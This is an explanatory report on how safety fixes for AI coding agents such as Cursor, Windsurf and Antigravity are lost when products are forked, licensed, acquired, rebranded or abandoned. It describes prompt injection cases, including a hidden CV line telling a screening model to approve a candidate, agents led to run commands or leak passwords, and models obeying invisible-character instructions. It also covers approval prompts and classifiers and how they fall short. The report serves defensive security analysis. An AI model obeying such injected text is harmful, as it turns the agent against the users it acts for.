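# Loss of safety fixes when AI agent products are forked, rebranded or acquired

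## How AI agent products are built, copied and sold

An AI agent product is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages, on a user's behalf. The best-known examples are coding agents, which read, write and run program code. They include Claude Code, Cursor, Google's Antigravity and Windsurf, which was renamed Devin Desktop in June 2026. Companies that make such products often start from somebody else's code. They copy an open-source project, pay for a licence or buy a whole company, and sometimes then change the product's name. The copy starts with the original's flaws. When one team later fixes a flaw, the other copies keep it until somebody applies the fix to them too. Their users can stay exposed to a publicly known flaw that another team fixed long ago.

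### The parts of an agent product

A coding agent is built around a language model, which by itself can only produce text. The maker adds a layer of ordinary software, called the harness, which sends text to the model, reads the reply and carries out the action it requests. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a user asks the agent to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests, reads the errors, finds and reads the relevant source files, edits them and runs the tests again. Each result goes back to the model as text, and the model uses it to choose the next step. According to Windsurf's *Security* (2025), older coding assistants make at most one model call before a person has to step in, while an agent strings together many calls and actions.

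Raschka argues in *Components of A Coding Agent* that the system around the model, called the harness, often matters as much to performance as the model itself. The same is true of safety, because the harness controls which of the model's requests take effect.

The harness sends the model instructions along with the user's request. Some come from the product's maker and some from files in the user's project. They share a limited context window with the conversation, file contents and command output. When the window fills up, Claude Code condenses the older material, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. A protection that exists only as an instruction to the model is therefore weaker than one written into the harness.

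The model acts through tools, which let it read and edit files, run commands and search the web. Users can add more tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Any service that supports MCP can connect to any agent that also supports it. For example, a team might connect its issue tracker, which would let the agent read tickets written by strangers.

All this runs inside a terminal or a code editor. Editors have their own features that can run code without a model, such as build tasks, debuggers and extensions (small add-on programs).

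Two further parts of the product are outside the program on the user's machine, and one of them is the maker's servers. In March 2025 Windsurf described an autocomplete feature that contacted its servers on every keystroke and an agent that contacted them at every reasoning step. The servers added information and passed the result to a model, which might run on Windsurf's hardware or an outside provider's. A company that copies the editor's code does not get the servers, the information they add or the model.

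The other is the extension store. Microsoft runs one for Visual Studio Code (VS Code), its free and widely used editor, but James Governor of the analyst firm RedMonk explains that Microsoft does not let products outside its Visual Studio family use it. Most editors based on VS Code instead use Open VSX, a registry run by the non-profit Eclipse Foundation; Cursor's *Migrate from VS Code* confirms that Cursor does. Any screening Microsoft does in its own store does not cover people who install extensions from Open VSX.

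### Prompt injection and the usual protections

Prompt injection means placing text in material that an agent reads so that the agent follows the writer's instructions. The Record gives the example of a company that uses a language model to screen job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the system to approve it for interview, and the system may obey the line instead of reading it as part of the document. With a coding agent, the text might be in a source file, a web page or a ticket, and the result might be a harmful command or a stolen password.

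Prompt injection has no complete fix. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the NCSC, the British government's cyber security agency, reviews the remedies researchers are working on, such as detecting attempts, training models to prioritise real instructions and marking which text is only data. In the agency's view, all of them impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two". It prefers to think of the model as a "confusable deputy", a system that an outsider can trick into misusing its real powers. In June 2026 Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem", according to *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026).

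Makers therefore put much effort into limiting what a misled model can do. The simplest limit is an approval step, where the agent must get the user's consent before acting. Cursor's *Agent Security* describes a typical arrangement. By default, the agent may read and search files freely and edit most files in the project, but it must ask before changing configuration files or running a terminal command. The user must approve each MCP connection, and then each tool call made through it. The built-in tools can contact only GitHub, web search providers and links that they retrieve directly.

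Users tire of constant permission questions, so products offer ways to avoid them. An allowlist is a list of commands that the agent may run without asking. Anthropic suggests it for routine tasks such as running a project's tests. A newer approach uses a classifier, a model that judges whether an action looks risky. From version 2.1.283, interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and in VS Code start in a mode where a classifier reviews most actions and blocks risky ones without consulting the user. Cursor offers both an allowlist and a classifier, and calls them "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary", which seems right. Much of a product's safety therefore depends on default settings, which its maker can change quickly.

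Workspace trust is older than coding agents and protects users when they open a folder of unfamiliar code. A project folder can contain settings and task definitions that make the editor run programs, and anyone who downloads the project downloads those too. According to Microsoft's *Workspace Trust*, VS Code opens a new folder in Restricted Mode, which disables or limits tasks, debugging, the terminal, many extensions and some settings until the user declares the folder trusted. Restricted Mode also disables AI agents, and Microsoft gives prompt injection as a reason to leave it on until the user has reviewed the project. Cursor inherited the feature but ships it turned off. Cursor says that restricted mode breaks its AI features and recommends opening untrusted code in a basic text editor.

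### From a flaw to a patch

A researcher who finds a way past one of these protections usually tells the maker privately. Cursor takes reports at a dedicated email address and promises to acknowledge them within five business days. The maker confirms the flaw, writes a patch and ships it in a new version. At about the same time somebody, usually the maker, publishes an advisory, which is a public notice of what the flaw allows and which versions have it. The flaw also gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, an identifier issued by an organisation that the CVE programme has authorised, so that everybody can refer to the same flaw. Sometimes the advisory comes out before there is a patch, and sometimes a maker patches the flaw and publishes nothing.

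Public databases then collect the records. A typical record, *CVE-2025-61590 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes a flaw in Cursor versions 1.6 and below that let attackers run code on a user's machine through VS Code workspace files. Cursor users can compare version numbers to see whether to update.

Someone running the same code under another name has a harder time finding out about its flaws. *Did You Forkget It?* (Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues, 2026) explains why using OSV, an open database that many scanning tools rely on. An OSV record can identify the commit that introduced a flaw and the commit that fixed it. A commit is one saved change in a project's history, with its own unique identifier. The database works out which commits in between have the flaw, but only in the project that the record names. A copy of that project gains new commits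 after the split, and their identifiers aren't in the database, so a query about them returns no flaws. Vulnerability databases follow only the major, well-known copies. Everybody else has to watch the original project's advisories by hand and work out each time whether the flaw applies. If nobody does, the result is what Lefeuvre and colleagues call a one-day vulnerability, a publicly known flaw that has a fix available somewhere but is still open in the product at hand.

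### Five ways code changes hands

A **fork** is a copy of a codebase that is then developed separately. The original project is called upstream and the copy downstream. (Programmers also use "fork" for the short-lived personal copies they make to propose changes, but those matter little here.) The downstream team gets the code with every flaw and fix it contained on the day it was copied. The team does not get upstream's staff, servers or private bug reports, and upstream has no obligations to the fork's users. Later fixes reach the fork only if the downstream team fetches them.

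Teams differ in how they handle changes to the product they forked. Windsurf stated in 2025 that it regularly merged Microsoft's changes to VS Code and would pick out serious security patches for immediate release. Qwen Code, a terminal agent from Alibaba's Qwen team, started from version 0.8.2 of Google's Gemini CLI, but Qwen writes that from its own version 0.1 onward, "we stopped syncing with upstream". Both policies are defensible. The Eclipse Foundation points out that forking VS Code gives a company a familiar product and lets it alter things that an extension cannot, but the company must keep reapplying its own changes to Microsoft's new versions. That work is real, though the foundation has a reason to emphasize it because it promotes a rival platform.

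Under a **licence**, a company pays to use code that its owner keeps. The licensee gets a copy of the code, and anything else depends on the contract. The most important case for agent products is Google's July 2025 deal with Windsurf. *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, a security researcher's account on Embrace The Red, describes a non-exclusive licence costing about $2.4 billion, which let Windsurf keep using and selling the same code. Nana Bianca's *Cognition, maker of the AI coding agent Devin, acquires Windsurf* instead attaches that sum to Google's hiring of Windsurf's chief executive, a co-founder and its research leaders, which left behind much of the 250-person staff. The two companies then developed one codebase separately, much as after a fork. Reports of problems that outsiders had sent to Windsurf were not part of the code, so they would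 reach Google only if the contract covered them or if someone who changed employers remembered to mention them.

**Acquisition.** Days later Cognition, the maker of a coding agent called Devin, bought Windsurf itself. The buyer of a company ordinarily gets everything the company still has, including its code, servers, customers, contracts, remaining staff and bug reports, and takes on its duties to users. But the people who understand the bug reports may already have left, and in this case some of the most senior had just gone to Google.

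**Rebrand.** A change of name should cause the least disruption of the five, since the code, staff, servers and obligations stay the same. Problems arise where systems or documents still use the old name. Cognition renamed Windsurf to Devin Desktop on 2 June 2026, and its *Devin Desktop FAQ* warns that device policies permitting only an application called "Windsurf" may flag or block the new one. Firewalls must also keep allowing the old Windsurf and Codeium addresses, because updates, including patches, still come from them. Older advisories remain filed under the old name, which newer users may not know.

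A new name can also come with new code. Cognition's *Windsurf is now Devin Desktop* announced both the new name and a local agent rewritten from scratch in another programming language, although the FAQ says that "only the name and branding are changing". The old agent, Cascade, remained available until 1 July.

**Abandonment** occurs when the maker stops work on a product. Installed copies keep running, and anyone can still fork open-source code, but nobody is left to receive reports or write patches. One example is Roo Code, a coding agent that runs inside VS Code. According to Kilo (2026), a competitor that was inviting Roo's users to switch, Matt Rubens announced on 21 April 2026 that the team would close Roo Code, after three million installs, to concentrate on a cloud product, and the code repository was due to become read-only on 15 May. Users who supplied their own keys for a model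 provider could keep using the last release indefinitely. Abandonment can also be partial. Cognition has put Windsurf's plug-in for the JetBrains editors into "maintenance mode" and recommends that people move off it.

### A short family tree

The products that recur in the documented cases descend from VS Code, Cline (an open-source coding agent for VS Code) or Gemini CLI.

| Product | Came from | By | Evidence for the descent |
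|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | VS Code | Fork | Cursor's own documentation |
| Windsurf, now Devin Desktop | VS Code | Fork, then acquisition and rebrand | Windsurf's own security page |
| Antigravity | Windsurf | Licence | Embrace The Red |
| Roo Code | Cline | Fork | Roo Code's identifiers |
| Kilo Code | Roo Code | Fork | Kilo's own account |
| Qwen Code | Gemini CLI | Fork | Qwen's own documentation |

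Most of these links rest on the makers' own statements. Cursor's *VS Code Migration* describes the editor as "based upon the VS Code codebase", and Qwen credits Gemini CLI in similar terms. The evidence for two links is weaker. Antigravity's descent from Windsurf was reported by an outside researcher who checked it for flaws reported to Windsurf months earlier, and Google may have its own account. Roo Code's descent from Cline is inferred from its identifier in Microsoft's extension store, which still ends in "roo-cline".

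The Windsurf line has also had more names than the table shows. According to *Windsurf*, a documentation page from the hosting firm fortrabbit, the company started as Codeium in 2022, renamed itself Windsurf in April 2025 and passed to Cognition that July, and its editor became Devin Desktop in June 2026.

Kilo Code has switched from one upstream project to another. It began in 2025 as a fork of Roo Code, but in April 2026 Kilo released a VS Code extension rebuilt on a different open-source agent, OpenCode. Within weeks it had taken in 21 OpenCode releases. The older 5.x version, still built from Roo's code, stayed available for people who preferred it, and the JetBrains version was also still using it at that point. Two users of Kilo Code may therefore be running unrelated codebases, one based on OpenCode, which is still active, and the other on Roo Code, which has shut down.

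## What counts as a safety fix, and what counts as losing one

A safety fix is any change to an agent product that closes or narrows a known flaw. A flaw is known once somebody has described it to the maker or to the public. Following the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a flaw is a weakness that somebody can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, or a set of conditions that lets somebody violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. Unwritten policies matter for agents because an agent's code can work as designed while the agent does something the user never agreed to, such as reading a web page and then sending the user's passwords to the page's author.

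The definition includes "narrows" because prompt injection has no complete fix. *Analysis and Remediation*, guidance from the flaw-disclosure coordination centre CERT/CC, distinguishes remediation, which removes a flaw, from mitigation, which reduces the damage but leaves the flaw in place. Counting only remediation would exclude most of the protections agents have. The change also need not be a patch. According to Microsoft's *Definition of a Security Vulnerability*, the remedy is typically a code change but can be a changed specification or the removal of a whole function.

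Counting CVE numbers misses some of these fixes. Under the CVE rules, bypassing an inherently imperfect detection technique should not normally count as a vulnerability. A filter for injected text is inherently imperfect, so a fork could drop one without anybody issuing a CVE. CVE numbers also identify flaws rather than fixes, so if a fix stops working in a later version, the old record still lists that version as safe until somebody notices.

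### Features, warnings and accepted risks

Workspace trust is a feature because it protects people from unfamiliar folders in general. It is also a safety fix wherever a maker relies on it to close a particular flaw. Removing it counts as losing a fix if that would reopen a flaw someone can name. Otherwise, removing it may be unwise, but no fix is lost.

A warning about a flaw doesn't count as a fix, because it leaves the product unchanged. In 2025, researchers showed that a project could run code in Cursor as soon as someone opened its folder. Cursor's maker then promised clearer guidance for users who wanted to turn on workspace trust, according to the security firm SOCRadar. CERT/CC regards such advice as a temporary measure at best. An approval step counts as a fix, because the product waits for the user's answer before acting. It may do little to limit the flaw, though, since users of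 Claude Code accept 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

An accepted risk is a flaw that the maker understands and decides to leave open. In *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk*, the security company Koi describes telling Google in November 2025 that Antigravity was recommending extensions whose names anybody could claim on Open VSX. Google closed the report twice in one day as something it would not fix. Koi explained again that the attacker did not need to break into anyone's account, and Google accepted the report the next day and marked the flaw as fixed on 1 January 2026. The two closures look more like a misreading of the report than an accepted risk.

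### Where a fix can live

What happens to a fix when a product changes hands depends mostly on where the fix is.

| Place | Somebody copies the code | Somebody swaps the model | The owner sells the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | The copy has the fix if upstream made it before the fork | No effect | The buyer gets it |
| Bundled component | The copy has that day's version and needs its own updates | No effect | The buyer gets it and must keep updating it |
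| Default setting | The copy has it until downstream changes it | Usually no effect | The buyer gets it and can change it |
| Instructions to the model | The copy has them if they are in the code, but not if a server adds them | The text stays, but its effect may change | The buyer gets them |
| The model's training | Stays behind unless the copy uses the same model | Disappears unless the new model learned the same thing | The buyer gets it only if the company owned the model |
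| The maker's servers | Stays behind | Depends on whether the servers support the new model | The buyer gets it and must keep it running |
| Extension store | Stays behind if the store excludes the copy | No effect | Depends on who runs the store, and on its terms |
| Written procedure | Stays behind | Old test results no longer apply | The buyer gets the document, but the people who followed it may leave |

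Source code is the most durable place for a safety fix, but a version number doesn't reliably show whether the fix is present. A fork with an old version number may still be safe, because maintainers can backport a fix, which means applying it to an older version without taking the rest of the newer one. Red Hat's *Appendix A. Glossary* describes this as Red Hat's own practice. Bundled components, such as the browser engine inside a code editor, have their own makers, so a fork's team has several upstream projects to watch.

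Some protections depend on more than the code that ships with the product. Claude Code's classifier mode, auto mode, also uses a probe on Anthropic's servers. The probe scans file contents, web pages and command output before the agent reads them, and adds a warning when the text looks like an injection. The classifier's instructions are a fixed template that ships with the product, but a separate Anthropic model has to run them. Someone who copied the template would have the classifier's rules without the probe or the model.

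Server-side protections can be missing even when nobody has forked the product. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* reported that auto mode excluded third-party platforms at its launch in March 2026. According to Anthropic, it reached the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft in June, at first for two models and only for users who opted in. Until then, users on those platforms still had approval prompts. If a user points Claude Code at a host other than Anthropic's own, the program still turns off the settings that an organisation manages through Anthropic's servers, as Anthropic's *Availability by model provider* explains.

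Microsoft's extension store protects users before and after they install an extension. According to Microsoft's *Security and Trust in Visual Studio Marketplace* (2025), the company scans extensions when they arrive and again later, and signs them so that VS Code can check them at installation. When Microsoft removes malware from the store, VS Code also uninstalls existing copies. By June 2025 Microsoft had reviewed 136 extensions for malicious code that year and removed 110. Forks that use Open VSX miss these removals, and Checkmarx's *How we take down malicious Visual Studio Code extensions* warns that malicious entries sometimes remain in other registries after Microsoft has acted. Pluto Security found in July 2026 that when users import their extensions from VS Code, the forks it tested download them again from Open VSX by name, and a stranger may have claimed the name there. According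 to the Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX and software sovereignty in the era of AI-driven developer tools*, Open VSX is adding its own checks before publication.

A written procedure might require somebody to read upstream's advisories every week, or to retest an old flaw before each release. People can stop following it without the product visibly changing. The CVE Program's rules do address company sales. They recommend that makers who issue their own CVE numbers cover both old and new brand names during and shortly after a merger, and that the body overseeing them review any maker that an acquisition materially affects.

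### What changes with the model

Many agent products let the user choose among models, so two people with the same version of the same product can have different protections. For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models, across 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attack usually had to trigger a specific harmful action without the agent's final reply revealing it. The success rate was 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model's capability was only weakly correlated with its resistance, so a maker who upgrades to a more capable model may weaken the product's defences.

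These rates do not predict how often attacks succeed in real use. The participants could read the conversation beforehand and knew which action to trigger, advantages that real attackers seldom have. They also chose which of the anonymised models to attack. Still, a 17-fold gap is large enough that a maker shouldn't assume a protection will still work after a change of model.

The harness also affects how well an agent resists attacks. *CARI* (2026) tested an injection attack on the same model in different harnesses. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, the attack succeeded 98.0% of the time in mini-swe-agent, a bare research harness, and 58.7% of the time in Claude Code. Against GPT-5.4-mini, it succeeded 84.7% of the time in mini-swe-agent and 61.3% in OpenAI's Codex. A company that licensed only the model would not get whatever accounts for the difference. The protection may be shallow, though,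 because these figures can't show whether the finished products resist harmful actions or only suspicious wording. In *Beyond the Payload* (2026), Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 resisted poisoned code repositories best and Codex with two GPT models worst, but the harness and the model changed together, so their effects can't be separated.

A weakness in a model affects every product built on it. Embrace The Red found that Gemini models follow instructions written in invisible characters, and that Antigravity and Google's other Gemini products inherited this behaviour. One repair to the model could therefore protect all of them. The same researcher got models in Antigravity to run the kind of commands they would often refuse, and calls such refusals "suggestions, and not a security boundary". A learned refusal is a weak fix, but it still counts under the definition here if training added it in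 response to a known flaw, because it narrows the flaw.

Researchers have begun to package security guidance for coding agents as text, as in *SkillShield* (2026). Such instructions are easy to copy, but their effect is harder to preserve. Anthropic's classifier let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, in most cases because it treated something the user had said as consent. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Wording that helps one model may not help another, so a maker who switches models has to test the instructions again.

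A maker can design a product to keep a protection when the model is swapped, though the user loses some convenience. According to Anthropic, if a user picks a model that auto mode does not support, Claude Code starts the session in manual mode and asks before most actions. If the server should review an action but returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action.

### The five kinds of loss

A downstream product has a **missed fix** when it has a flaw that upstream has fixed and has adopted neither that fix nor an equivalent. The best evidence is a test that finds the flaw in downstream's latest release but not in upstream's. Searching downstream's commit history for upstream's fix is quicker but identifies only possible missed fixes. When Lefeuvre and colleagues label a fork vulnerable on such evidence, they mean that it lacks a known patch, not that anyone has demonstrated a working attack.

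A **delayed fix** is one that downstream took only after a period of exposure. The evidence is the date upstream released the fix and the date downstream released it to its own users. Between those dates, an attacker could study upstream's change to learn how to attack the fork. A missed fix may later become a delayed one, so a finding of either kind needs a date.

A **safeguard left behind** is a protection that works in the original product, sits outside the copied code and has no replacement in the copy. An investigator would look for an attack that fails in the original but succeeds in the copy, even though the relevant code is the same, and would also need documentation or network traffic showing where the protection is.

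An **undone fix** worked in the product being examined until a later change, such as a rewrite, a new default or a different model, broke it. To show this, the earlier version must pass the same test that the later version fails. Without the earlier pass, the fix may never have worked. CVE numbers can't show whether a fix was undone, because the rules allow a flaw that survives an incomplete fix to get a new number or keep the old one.

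A **lost report** occurs when someone reports a flaw, nobody fixes it, and the product passes to a new owner who never receives or never assesses the report. The report is usually easy to document because researchers publish timelines, but it is much harder for outsiders to establish what the new owner knew. Antigravity's inherited flaws are therefore only a possible case.

### Hard cases

A fix can be present in a fork but disabled. Cursor inherited the code for workspace trust but turned the feature off by default. Oasis Security's *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)* (2025) demonstrated that, with workspace trust off, a malicious project can run code in Cursor without any prompt. Because the default was what protected people, "undone fix" fits this case best.

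Cursor's default is also an accepted risk. According to Imperva's *Cursor's Magic Comes with a Catch*, somebody raised the problem publicly in November 2023, and Cursor's maintainer replied that the feature was off by default and users could enable it. Both labels apply because one describes how the protection was lost and the other describes what the maker decided. CIRCL's *CWE-1188* reproduces a standard category for insecure defaults that the maker expects someone else to change. The CVE rules advise treating insecure defaults as vulnerabilities but let the issuing organisation exempt ones that are consistently documented and widely known, so Cursor and its critics could disagree about whether this default is a vulnerability.

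A safety fix isn't lost if a fork's developers close the flaw with different code, even though upstream's commit is absent. Such rewrites are common enough to distort a count of lost fixes. Lefeuvre and colleagues manually checked 195 cases in which a fork appeared not to have patched a flaw, and found an equivalent patch in 60 of them. Comparing code can therefore show which forks to test for a flaw, but it can't replace the test.

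The security company Tenable reported a prompt injection flaw to Windsurf on 15 July 2025. According to Tenable's *Windsurf Prompt Injection via Filename*, Windsurf replied in August that the bug was in its queue, and in September that it was still considering a solution and believed existing protections helped. Tenable published on 14 October, when no fix was available. Cognition acquired Windsurf in July, but the report was not lost, since Windsurf's staff were still discussing it in September. Users were exposed, but this counts as an unfixed flaw rather than a lost fix because no fix had been released.

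If a maker replaces the model in its own product and a trained refusal disappears, that counts as an undone fix. If a fork lacks the refusal because it started with a different model from upstream's, that counts as a safeguard left behind. One successful attack is weak evidence of either, since even the most resistant model in the competition sometimes failed. Showing the loss requires a difference in attack success rates over many attempts, with the harness unchanged.

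A new owner may read an old report, reproduce the flaw and decide to accept it. Users are then as exposed as if the report had been lost, but a better handover would not have helped them, because somebody would have to persuade the owner to fix the flaw. Showing that the owner accepted it requires a dated decision by people who understood the flaw, not just a ticket closed without explanation.

### One flaw with different dates

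In an invented example, a change to a coding agent called Heron on 10 January introduces a flaw that lets a project file run commands without approval. On 10 March another company forks Heron and names its product Wren. On 10 April Heron's team publicly fixes the flaw in the source code, but Wren still has it. The outcome depends on what Wren's developers do next and on other details of the example.

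| What happens | Result |
|---|---|
| Wren's developers never take the patch or write their own | Missed fix |
| They release the patch on 10 June | Delayed fix, with 61 days of exposure |
| They fork on 10 May instead of 10 March | No loss, because the copy includes the patch |
| They fork on 10 May, and a rewrite in August removes the patch | Undone fix |
| They fork in December, before the flaw exists | No flaw, unless they later merge Heron's faulty code without the patch |
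| Heron's April fix is a filter on its own servers | Safeguard left behind, whether the fork is in March or in May |
| The April fix is new training for a hosted model that both products use | No loss, because both get it together |
| Wren then switches to a model without that training | Undone fix |
| Heron's team gets a private report in April but fixes nothing, and the report never reaches the company that buys Heron in June | Lost report |

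The delay is counted from 10 April. Wren had the flaw for a month before that, but so did Heron, and there was no fix to take. The fork date determines whether a fork includes a patch in the source code, but it makes no difference for a filter on Heron's servers, because no copy of the code would include the filter. The same fix can also be lost twice. If Wren's developers release the patch in June and delete it by accident in August, the fix is first delayed and then undone.

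## How often fixes fail to reach forks: the evidence from open-source software

Open-source projects publish their commit histories, so researchers can check when the original project fixed a flaw and whether a fork took the fix. Companies that sell agent products mostly keep theirs private, so the best measurements of missed and delayed fixes come from ordinary open-source software, such as emulators, cryptocurrencies and the Linux code inside phones. Some popular forks lack fixes for serious flaws, and the fixes that do arrive can take months. The problem is harder to express as a percentage, partly because the largest counts include huge numbers of copies that nobody uses.

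### Following a flaw from a project into its forks

Lefeuvre and colleagues made the largest count. They used Software Heritage, a public archive of source code with more than 5 billion commits, because it links projects to their forks. The archive stores each commit once, however many projects contain it, so a project and its fork share the same history up to the point where they split.

For each flaw, they applied this rule:

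1. Start at the commit that introduced the flaw.
2. Walk forward through every later commit that builds on it, in any project.
3. Mark a commit as patched if it is the fix, or if any of its parents is patched. (A commit's parents are the commits it directly builds on.)
4. Label all the other commits on the walk potentially vulnerable.

One example is PANDA, a program-analysis tool that began as a fork of QEMU, a program that emulates a whole computer. PANDA has developed separately for more than a decade and has rarely taken commits from QEMU. The flaw, CVE-2019-13164, is treated as present from QEMU's first commit, so the search for vulnerable commits starts there and moves forward through the commit history, following both projects after PANDA split off. QEMU later fixed the flaw, and every commit that builds on the fix is patched. PANDA's history doesn't include the fix, so its commits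 are potentially vulnerable up to the newest.

Most commits have one parent, but a merge, which joins two lines of development, has at least two. Under the rule, a merge counts as patched if any of its parents is patched. That is usually correct, but when the two lines conflict, the person merging them can discard the fix by keeping the old version of the code. The merge would still count as patched even though the fix is gone.

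The rule more often makes the opposite error, flagging a fork that is safe. A fork's developers may copy in just the fix, which programmers call cherry-picking, instead of merging everything. Git, the program that most projects use to record their history, computes a commit's identifier from the commit's contents and its parents. The copied fix has different parents, so it gets a new identifier. The rule looks for the old identifier, so it misses the fix.

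When a developer copies a commit, Git can add a line naming the original, but only if the developer asks for it. Lefeuvre and colleagues searched for those lines first. For the cases they audited, they also compared patch IDs, which are fingerprints of the changed lines and stay the same when a commit is copied. The audit confirmed 69% of the flagged cases (a precision of 0.69), compared with the 41% it would have confirmed without patch IDs. Patch IDs don't help when developers rewrite a fix to suit code that has changed, so somebody still has to read the code.

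### From 2.2 million forks to 135 cases

The count started from 7,162 projects that have had flaws recorded in OSV, the open vulnerability database, and reached 2.2 million forks with at least one potentially vulnerable commit of their own. That figure includes forks that have since taken the fix. The forks were spread very unevenly across projects, with an average of 432 per project and a median of five.

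Lefeuvre and colleagues then narrowed the set to forks that people probably use and flaws that probably matter. In the table, a pair is one flaw in one fork.

| Condition | What remained |
|---|---|
| The fork has had a potentially vulnerable commit of its own | 2.2 million forks |
| The newest commit on some branch still lacks the fix | 1.7 million forks |
| The fork has over 100 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users) and over 10 forks of its own | 1,364 forks, 30,665 pairs |
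| The flaw is of high severity and the fork's main branch is still active | 1,040 pairs |
| The fork still has every file that the fix changed | 586 pairs in 86 forks |
| The database identifies the fix precisely, and patch IDs show no copy of it | 195 pairs in 41 forks |
| An author finds no equivalent patch in the code | 135 pairs |

The 0.69 is the share of alarms that the audit upheld, not the share of forks that lack a fix. Calculating the share of forks would also require the number of popular forks that inherited a serious flaw and then fixed it, which the study doesn't report. The researchers also couldn't estimate how many unpatched forks their method missed. The sample is lopsided too, since one fork supplied 100 of the 195 pairs and another supplied eight. Without those two forks, the precision falls from 0.69 to 0.60.

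The researchers left out eight pairs in forks marked as deprecated or not intended for use, and notified the maintainers of the rest. They received 13 responses, which confirmed nine flaws and rejected four. Maintainers of a Linux fork for Sony's Xperia phones fixed theirs within days. Most of the others who confirmed a flaw said they lacked the people to deal with it. Nine confirmations is a small number, but they came from people who know the code, and most of the remaining maintainers hadn't answered.

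Fixes may go missing more because of a shortage of people than because of the split between two teams. *Missing Security-Fix Backporting for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) looked at fixes that had to travel only between branches of one project. It found 69,865 fixes to workflows, the files that tell GitHub which commands to run automatically (for instance, when somebody proposes a change), on the main branches of 24,238 projects. It then checked the release branches, where projects keep particular versions of their software. Of the 303,299 release branches that had the workflow in question, 74% still had the weakness, even though the projects had already fixed it on their main branches. The figure depends on an automated scanner and includes branches that may see little use, so I would not read it as 74% of users being exposed. It does suggest that fixes go missing even when nobody has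 forked the project.

### How long fixes take

In *Mind the Gap*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how long fixes took to reach forks as well as how often they were missing. They started from 2,000 of the most-starred projects on GitHub, which had about 5.8 million forks in total. They kept the 3,820 forks that had at least ten stars, a commit within the past year and at least 100 commits of their own.

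The researchers traced 33,767 commits from the day they were written, through acceptance by upstream, to adoption by the last fork that took them. The median time was 3.17 days, but a tenth of the commits took more than 50. Pulling, the stage in which forks fetch what upstream has already accepted, accounted for 72.9% of the total delay. Forks pulled 38.8% of the traced commits late, while upstream's maintainers reviewed 13.7% of contributions late.

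"Late" here means slower than the average for that stage, not past a deadline, and a late change may have put nobody at risk. The traced commits include many kinds of changes besides security fixes. Time is measured until the last fork has the change, so one slow fork can lengthen the figure for a whole family. The study supports the claim that the slowest stage is forks pulling in changes, but it doesn't show how long a typical security fix takes.

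Forks that pull from upstream often can still receive changes late. Zhu and colleagues found 414 forks that had pulled more than 1,000 times but still had an average pulling delay of over ten days. They suggest that these forks may update in bursts or take only some of upstream's changes.

The biggest limitation of the delay figures is that they include only commits that eventually reached a fork. A fix that a fork never takes has no arrival date, so it can't raise the average. A fork could therefore have a short average delay because it took the easy changes at once and skipped all the hard ones.

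In *BlockScope*, Yi, Fang and colleagues (2022) took 38 security patches from Bitcoin and Ethereum and searched 16 forks of the two for code resembling the unpatched versions. They found 110 unpatched flaws in 13 of the forks, 101 with their automated tool and nine by hand. In another 138 cases, the fork already had the fix. So about 44% of the fixes that applied to these forks were missing. This is the closest figure in this literature to a rate of missed fixes, but it covers only a few cryptocurrency projects.

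The researchers then measured the delay for the fixes that had arrived. In the Ethereum forks, half of these fixes came out within about 100 days. Six Bitcoin forks had enough fixes to analyse, and most of these forks usually took more than 200 days to release one. Only DigiByte kept up with Bitcoin's own release schedule. It had the shortest delays of the six, but it also had 11 open flaws, and its developers answered none of the researchers' reports about them.

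Yi and colleagues also traced how the 110 flaws got into the forks. In 41 cases, the flaw was already in the code when it was forked. In 25, the fork's developers later fetched the flawed commit from upstream but not the fix that followed it. The other 44 involved several commits that were harmful only in combination. Selective updating can therefore bring in a flaw that the fork didn't have before.

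Developers also responded unevenly to the reports. Dogecoin's developers quickly released a new version after fixing two flaws with CVE numbers, but put flaws without numbers on a to-do list. This is a bad sign for agent products, since some of their fixes never get a CVE number.

In *Estimating Patch Propagation Times across (Blockchain) Forks*, Andreina, Marson and Alluminio (2022) used GitHub data and also found long delays. Some forked currencies addressed critical Bitcoin flaws tens of months after disclosure.

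### Changes that start in a fork

Zhu and colleagues also report that the median fork had offered only about 7% of its own commits to upstream. Many of the rest are presumably customisations that upstream wouldn't want. The figure measures changes going from forks to upstream, so it doesn't show how many of upstream's fixes the forks have.

Some of these changes are security fixes, though. The researchers built a tool to find useful changes in one fork that were missing from the original project or from sibling forks. They reviewed 153 security-related cases by hand and judged 83 to be potential one-day vulnerabilities, because the other project had not applied the fix. They produced demonstrations for 35 of these.

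The 83 include not only known CVEs in bundled components, such as the Dropbear remote-login software, but also missing compiler protections and insecure build settings. The tool had selected changes that looked both missing and easy to transfer, so 83 out of 153 is not a rate for forks in general. The result does show that upstream can be the project that needs the fix, and that a fork's team won't learn from upstream's advisories what a sibling fork has repaired.

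### tokio-tar

The Rust library async-tar shows what can happen when a fix is ready but the project has no active maintainer. Edera's *TARmageddon (CVE-2025-62518)* describes a flaw the security company found in the library, which unpacks tar archives, and in a chain of forks descended from it. If an archive gave two different sizes for the same file, the library could use the wrong one and unpack extra files that a security scanner had not checked. In the worst case, an attacker could run code on the victim's machine.

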